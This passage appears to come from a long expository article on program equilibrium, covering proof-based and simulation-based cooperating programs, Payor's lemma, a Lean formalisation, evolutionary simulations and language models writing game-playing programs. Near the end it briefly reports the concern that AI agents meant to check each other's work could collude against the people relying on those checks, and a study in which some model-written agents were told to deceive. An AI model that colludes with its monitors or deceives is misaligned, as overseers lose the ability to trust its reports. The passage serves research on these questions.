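Oesterheld's simulation-based agent, the ε-grounded FairBot, avoids this search. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting move. When two of them meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain stops at each level with probability ε. With ε = 0.01, this takes about a hundred levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it. With the payoffs used here, two such programs are in equilibrium if ε is at most ½. Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program is slightly exploitable,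 because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

Oesterheld argued that simulation is more efficient than proof. Critch and colleagues reply that verification can be faster than mutual simulation if a program starts its search with hypotheses that would break the loop of programs reasoning about each other. Their agents go through strings in alphabetical order, but only to keep the definitions simple, and the researchers point out that real verification software uses heuristics.

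This is a good reply for matches that end in cooperation. Whoever writes a FairBot knows from Critch's theorem roughly what the proof looks like and can have FairBot check it early, and checking a given proof is fast. The reply helps less with defection, because FairBot may defect only if no proof of cooperation exists within its budget, and reordering an exhaustive search doesn't shorten it. FairBot can sometimes stop early if it finds a proof that the opponent defects, since a sound theory won't also prove that the opponent cooperates. That works against DefectBot, but FairBot must still search every proof within its budget when the opponent's behaviour is hard to prove either way.

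Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the proof-based FairBot and the ε-grounded one cooperate with each other, so designers who disagree about which method is better can still cooperate. The proof-based program cooperates if PA proves that the ε-grounded one does. The ε-grounded program cooperates if the proof-based one does, since it either cooperates anyway or copies the other program's action. PA can prove both facts, so it can prove that if the ε-grounded program provably cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that the ε-grounded program cooperates, and so both programs cooperate.

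PrudentBot needs a small change because it requires proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. Oesterheld's version accepts a probability of at least θ. The two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, and otherwise PrudentBot defects.

These results use unbounded proof search because Oesterheld considered the search budget a detail that mattered little for his purpose. The budget does affect running time, though. An ε-grounded FairBot that plays against a proof-based one usually has to run it, and so has to wait for the proof search that simulation was meant to avoid.

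### Payor's lemma

In 2023, Critch published another route to cooperation, based on a lemma by James Payor, in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*.

> **Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

The proof takes five lines:

1. x → (□x → x). This is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x). If x is provable, then by line 1 so is □x → x.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
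4. □(□x → x), because PA has just proved line 3.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

Löb's proof needs a sentence built to refer to its own provability. It also needs the step from □S to □□S, which says that if S is provable, then it is provable that S is provable. In the bounded version, that step requires e(m) symbols. Payor's proof uses neither the self-referential sentence nor this step. Line 4 puts a box in front of a sentence, but only after PA has proved that sentence, whereas Löb's argument has to reason about a proof that may not exist. By Critch's count, a proof of group cooperation takes about 6 lines this way, compared with about 18 if it starts by proving Löb's theorem.

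To use the lemma, each agent cooperates if it can prove □x → x, where x is "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) interprets □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. If every member follows this rule, a proof that the group is trustworthy leads everyone to cooperate. This is the lemma's assumption, so everyone cooperates. Critch's theorem covers three agents whose theories may differ, as long as each extends PA. "Provable" then means provable in all three theories.

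With two players, let A be "the agent cooperates" and B "its opponent cooperates". The agent's rule is

A ↔ □(□A → B).

The agent cooperates if PA proves □A → B, where A means that the agent cooperates and B means that its opponent does. A commenter under *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* showed that it acts exactly like FairBot, which cooperates exactly when B is provable. If B is provable, so is □A → B, and the agent cooperates. Conversely, if the agent cooperates, then □A → B is provable. Since A is equivalent to the statement that □A → B is provable, PA can prove A, and therefore also □A. From □A and □A → B, PA proves B.

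Supporters of the approach came to similar conclusions. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) argued for it because a proof using possible worlds has to go only two worlds deep to rule out defection, compared with four for Löb's method. A follow-up by the same author four months later was titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. Payor, who had proposed five related designs in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), added a note that they might be closer to Löb's theorem than he had first thought.

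For ordinary provability, Payor's lemma gives a shorter proof but no new behaviour. It may be more useful when the box means something else, such as high probability. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) explains why Löb's theorem fails there. Löb's theorem makes trusting one's belief in x equivalent to believing x, but someone can be confident that their estimate of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. The post considers Payor's lemma a better candidate for a probabilistic version, but doesn't arrive at a decision procedure.

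A version of the lemma for limited proof lengths also looks attractive, since the lemma avoids the step that made Critch's earlier theorem hard. He sketched one in the comments under his post, but had not yet worked out the lengths precisely. Length limits also make the agent's rule riskier. Suppose the agent looks for a proof of "if my cooperation has a proof of at most n symbols, my opponent cooperates", and its own search extends far beyond n. Against DefectBot, the agent's cooperation has no proof of at most n symbols. If the agent's search limit is large enough, it can prove this by checking every string of that length or shorter. The "if" part is then provably false, which makes the whole sentence provable, so the agent cooperates with DefectBot. This can't happen without length limits, because PA never proves that a sentence has no proof at all. Another proposal in the comments sets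 n slightly higher than the length of the proof that the agent finds. Whenever the agent cooperates, its cooperation then has a proof of at most n symbols, so the "if" part is true and the opponent must cooperate too.

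## Open-source games between agents that search for proofs

Critch's theorem determines how FairBot with a proof budget plays against a copy of itself. In 2022, Critch and colleagues used it to work out matches between several other similar programs, and listed ten open problems. They paired DUPOC, the bounded FairBot, with its mirror image CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). CUPOD searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise.

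CUPOD seems more cooperative than DUPOC, which no opponent can exploit. CUPOD defects only if it proves that its opponent defects, so it never exploits anyone. With a proof budget of ten symbols, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because ten symbols are too few to prove anything about DefectBot. With a budget of a billion, it proves that DefectBot defects and therefore defects too.

Yet two CUPODs with large budgets defect against each other, even though they cooperate by default. The argument is the same as for DUPOC, with C and D exchanged. A short proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Critch's theorem such a proof exists, and both find it.

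At several talks, Critch and colleagues asked a total of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DUPOC does against itself, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% wrongly predicted that the program would run out its search without finding a proof and defect. The poll was informal, but such a large majority suggests that intuition is a poor guide to these games.

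DUPOC needs a proof that its opponent cooperates. CIMCIC, "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", needs only a proof of the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It is still unexploitable, because whenever it cooperates, the "if" part is true and its opponent must cooperate too. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other when k is large. A proof that both cooperate can be extended in a few lines to prove the sentence each is looking for, so a short enough proof of mutual cooperation makes both cooperate. By Critch's theorem, such a proof exists for large k. CIMCIC and DUPOC cooperate with each other for the same reason.

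### An affidavit for institutions

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could cooperate in this way, with their bylaws and procedures as the source code. They imagine two institutions that inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, then sign a "cooperative affidavit" predicting that both will cooperate. Members of each institution read it and conclude that the other will cooperate. Since each institution's policy is to cooperate once it reaches that conclusion, the prediction comes true. The affidavit is not a contract and adds no penalties.

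Two CUPOD-like institutions, by contrast, may cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, so greater openness could set off mutual defection. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to consider adopting DUPOC-like policies first.

The proposal assumes that institutions can reason about their own reasoning, including how much effort it takes to reach a conclusion. It also relies on an argument that refers to itself as a whole, whereas the usual proof of Löb's theorem contains a single self-referring sentence. The first of the ten open problems is whether Löb's theorem has a proof of the affidavit's form.

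A bigger difficulty is that an institution can change its policy after the inspection, unlike a program, which runs the code its opponent has read. The affidavit works only if something else keeps the policies in place, which is a large part of a contract's purpose. Critch and colleagues allow for some unreliability with a version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. When q is at least ½ and the budget is large, two of these agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. But each still needs a proof about the other's probability of cooperating, and nobody can give such a proof for an institution.

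### A concrete proof system

The 2022 paper made some assumptions about the proof system's efficiency but did not specify the system. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, S, and checked the theory in Lean. Their degree-16 bound on the work needed to check proofs replaces one of those assumptions. Proving the bound took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines.

The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, but AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, over about two months. Lean checks every proof, so readers only have to trust that ten basic definitions, such as that of proof length, capture what the researchers meant. The researchers prove what each program would do rather than running the matches, because searching every proof up to a large budget is impractical.

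### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The natural argument is by symmetry, since each program is the other with C and D exchanged. But they noticed that exchanging the letters in the programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker. If C stands for 0 and D for 1, for example, arithmetic treats the two actions differently, so the exchange may turn a valid proof into an invalid one.

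Duclaux and colleagues designed S to close this gap. S is PA with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom saying that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. Every symbol counts equally towards a proof's length. Swapping the two constants throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. They also had to devise program names that change correctly under the swap, because the number that encodes a program contains no constants to swap.

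In this system, the exchange turns "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC" into "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". DUPOC looks for a proof of the first sentence and CUPOD for a proof of the second. If they have the same budget, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had found a proof that CUPOD cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every budget, not only for large ones.

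The proof depends heavily on the design of S. In a system that assigns fixed numbers to C and D, the two sentences may not be exact mirror images, so one search could succeed where the other fails. The proof also requires equal budgets. It would be strange if the outcome depended on which action is numbered 0, so the conjecture probably holds more widely, but this proof does not show that.

### Why DIMCID always defects

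DIMCID, "defect if my cooperation implies defection", looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and defects if it finds one. Critch and colleagues designed it to pre-empt exploitation. In an exercise they marked as easy, they stated that DIMCID and CooperateBot both cooperate when they play each other.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that this is wrong. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "I cooperate" is provably false, and an "if" sentence whose first part is false is true whatever its second part is. A few more lines prove the sentence DIMCID is searching for, so it defects. Since a short proof that it defects makes it defect, Critch's theorem implies that it does defect once its budget is large enough. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour, so DIMCID acts like DefectBot. This also answers one of the open problems by showing that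 DUPOC and DIMCID defect against each other.

CIMCIC avoids this trap. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove the sentence CIMCIC searches for, so CIMCIC would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound system therefore has no such proof.

### The matches that remain undecided

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. They determined the outcomes of 69 pairs. The other nine all involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, and their outcomes depend on whether a program can prove, within its budget, that a search with the same budget fails.

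One example is the game between DUPOC and DBot. DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does. DUPOC defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. DUPOC will cooperate too if it can prove that DBot cooperates. But DUPOC defects against DefectBot only because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so it must prove, in at most k symbols, that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DUPOC defects and exploits DBot.

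Some failed searches have no proof of failure that short. One example is a program that looks for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be wrong. It therefore finds nothing and defects, so the statement that it defects is true but has no proof within the budget. CUPOD's failed search for a proof that DUPOC defects against it is another example, because DUPOC does defect.

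In the nine undecided matches, a proof that fits the budget would also give S a proof, in about k symbols, that S has no contradiction of length about k. The bounded consistency problem is whether a theory can prove this so briefly. For any particular n, S can prove that it has no contradiction of length n by checking every string up to that length, but that proof is enormous. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) reports that, for PA, Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε above 0, and Pavel Pudlák proved that a number of symbols polynomial in n is enough. Neither result settles whether n symbols are enough.

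Pudlák's survey, *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), gives tighter bounds for certain theories with finitely many axioms and a rule that shortens proofs. In these theories, the shortest proof has at least about n/(log n)² symbols and at most a constant times n. The answer for a budget of n could still depend on the constant. Pudlák's proofs can also reuse a proved line, whereas a proof in S must derive it again for each use. The outcome of a match could therefore depend on how the system counts symbols, which has little to do with strategy.

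PrudentBot is not one of the twelve programs, but it has the same difficulty. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a bounded version exists, and Duclaux and colleagues defined one that uses the same budget k for both of its searches. Here are three of its matches, with PrudentBot's action first:

| Opponent | If no proof of failure fits the budget | If one fits |
|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | D, D | C, C |
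| **Itself** | D, D | C, C |
| **CUPOD** | D, C | D, D |

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. DUPOC and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot, but only because their proof searches fail. The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem by making its check for this defection in PA+1, but the bounded one makes both of its checks in S.

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for bounded agents "with the right parameters". For a PrudentBot with a single budget, nobody knows whether this is true. But the remark seems defensible if the second search gets a vastly larger budget than the first, enough to write out a check of every string of up to k symbols. PrudentBot can then prove that the second search will find a proof that its copy defects against DefectBot. Either no proof of up to k symbols shows that DefectBot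 cooperates, and the written-out check proves that the copy defects, or there is such a proof, in which case S is inconsistent and proves everything, including that the copy defects. This reasoning has a short proof that covers every k, so it fits within the first budget, and Critch's theorem then shows that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy.

### Populations of programs

The outcomes of individual matches can be used to study which programs would spread in a population. Duclaux and colleagues considered eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD and four that simulate their opponents against simple test programs. These four include DBot and TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. A player gets 3 for exploiting the other, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. For the two undecided pairs, DUPOC against DBot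 and against EBot, the researchers assumed that no proof of failure fits the budget.

If players may choose their programs at random, the game has 21 "extreme" equilibria, and every other equilibrium is a mixture of these. In 16 of them both players always cooperate, in four both always defect, and in one they both cooperate with probability 11/18. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players use it at least one ninth of the time in each.

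The researchers then simulated 1,000 populations, each starting with a random mixture of programs. A program became more common when it earned more than the average. Every population reached full cooperation, and DUPOC survived in all of them, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. DefectBot can invade a population of CooperateBots, but none of the eight programs can earn more against a population of DUPOCs than DUPOC itself does.

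Under other assumptions, slightly fewer populations reach full cooperation. Adding two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one particular program, lowers the share to 97.5%. The troll that targets DUPOC cooperates even with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. If the two undecided pairs cooperate instead, the share is 95.9%.

These simulations impose no penalty for proof search, although Critch and colleagues had suggested including one in studies of this kind. Once everyone cooperates, CooperateBot and DUPOC get the same payoff, so even a small penalty for searching would favour CooperateBot. If CooperateBot became common enough, DefectBot could return.

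### When programs see only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that know only roughly which program they face. Each program receives a probability for every program its opponent might be. It cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least a fixed threshold, which the researchers call caution. They measure transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

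When caution is 0.8 and transparency is 0.47, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. At a transparency of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency. The transparency threshold is 0.14 at a caution of 0.5, and programs that require certainty need full transparency.

In these cases, programs that behave alike are hard to tell apart. If instead programs with similar code are hard to tell apart, the threshold at a caution of 0.8 is 0.57. The jump is sharp partly because every program in the model switches to cooperation at the same fixed level. If the undecided pairs cooperate, there is no single threshold, but full cooperation still appears at high transparency.

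A more general theorem implies that information about the opponent helps only if it reveals something about how the opponent will act. Suppose each player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. Then, if players don't choose programs at random, the equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

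Cooperation between the players can be bad for everyone else. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work, where mutual cooperation would mean colluding against the people who rely on those checks. Levine warns that agents that can read each other's code might collude in ways humans cannot detect.

### Programs written by language models

People wrote all the programs discussed so far, but in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs. They first tested whether models can understand such code, using 239 existing programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies'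 names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code.

Next, the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense. Each run had ten matches of ten rounds. Between matches, the model could read the opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. They did this most in the first match and much less afterwards, when they relied more on the history of play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat.

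Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. When the researchers simulated evolution among the three types, the payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and of deceptive agents were both stable.

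This is weak evidence about Löbian cooperation because repeated play can sustain cooperation even when nobody reads any code, and the experiment did not use formal verification. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner left open whether code written by language models could meet machine-checkable safety proofs. Less than a year later, AI agents wrote most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues, so it now seems feasible to test models that both write programs and prove how their opponents will act.
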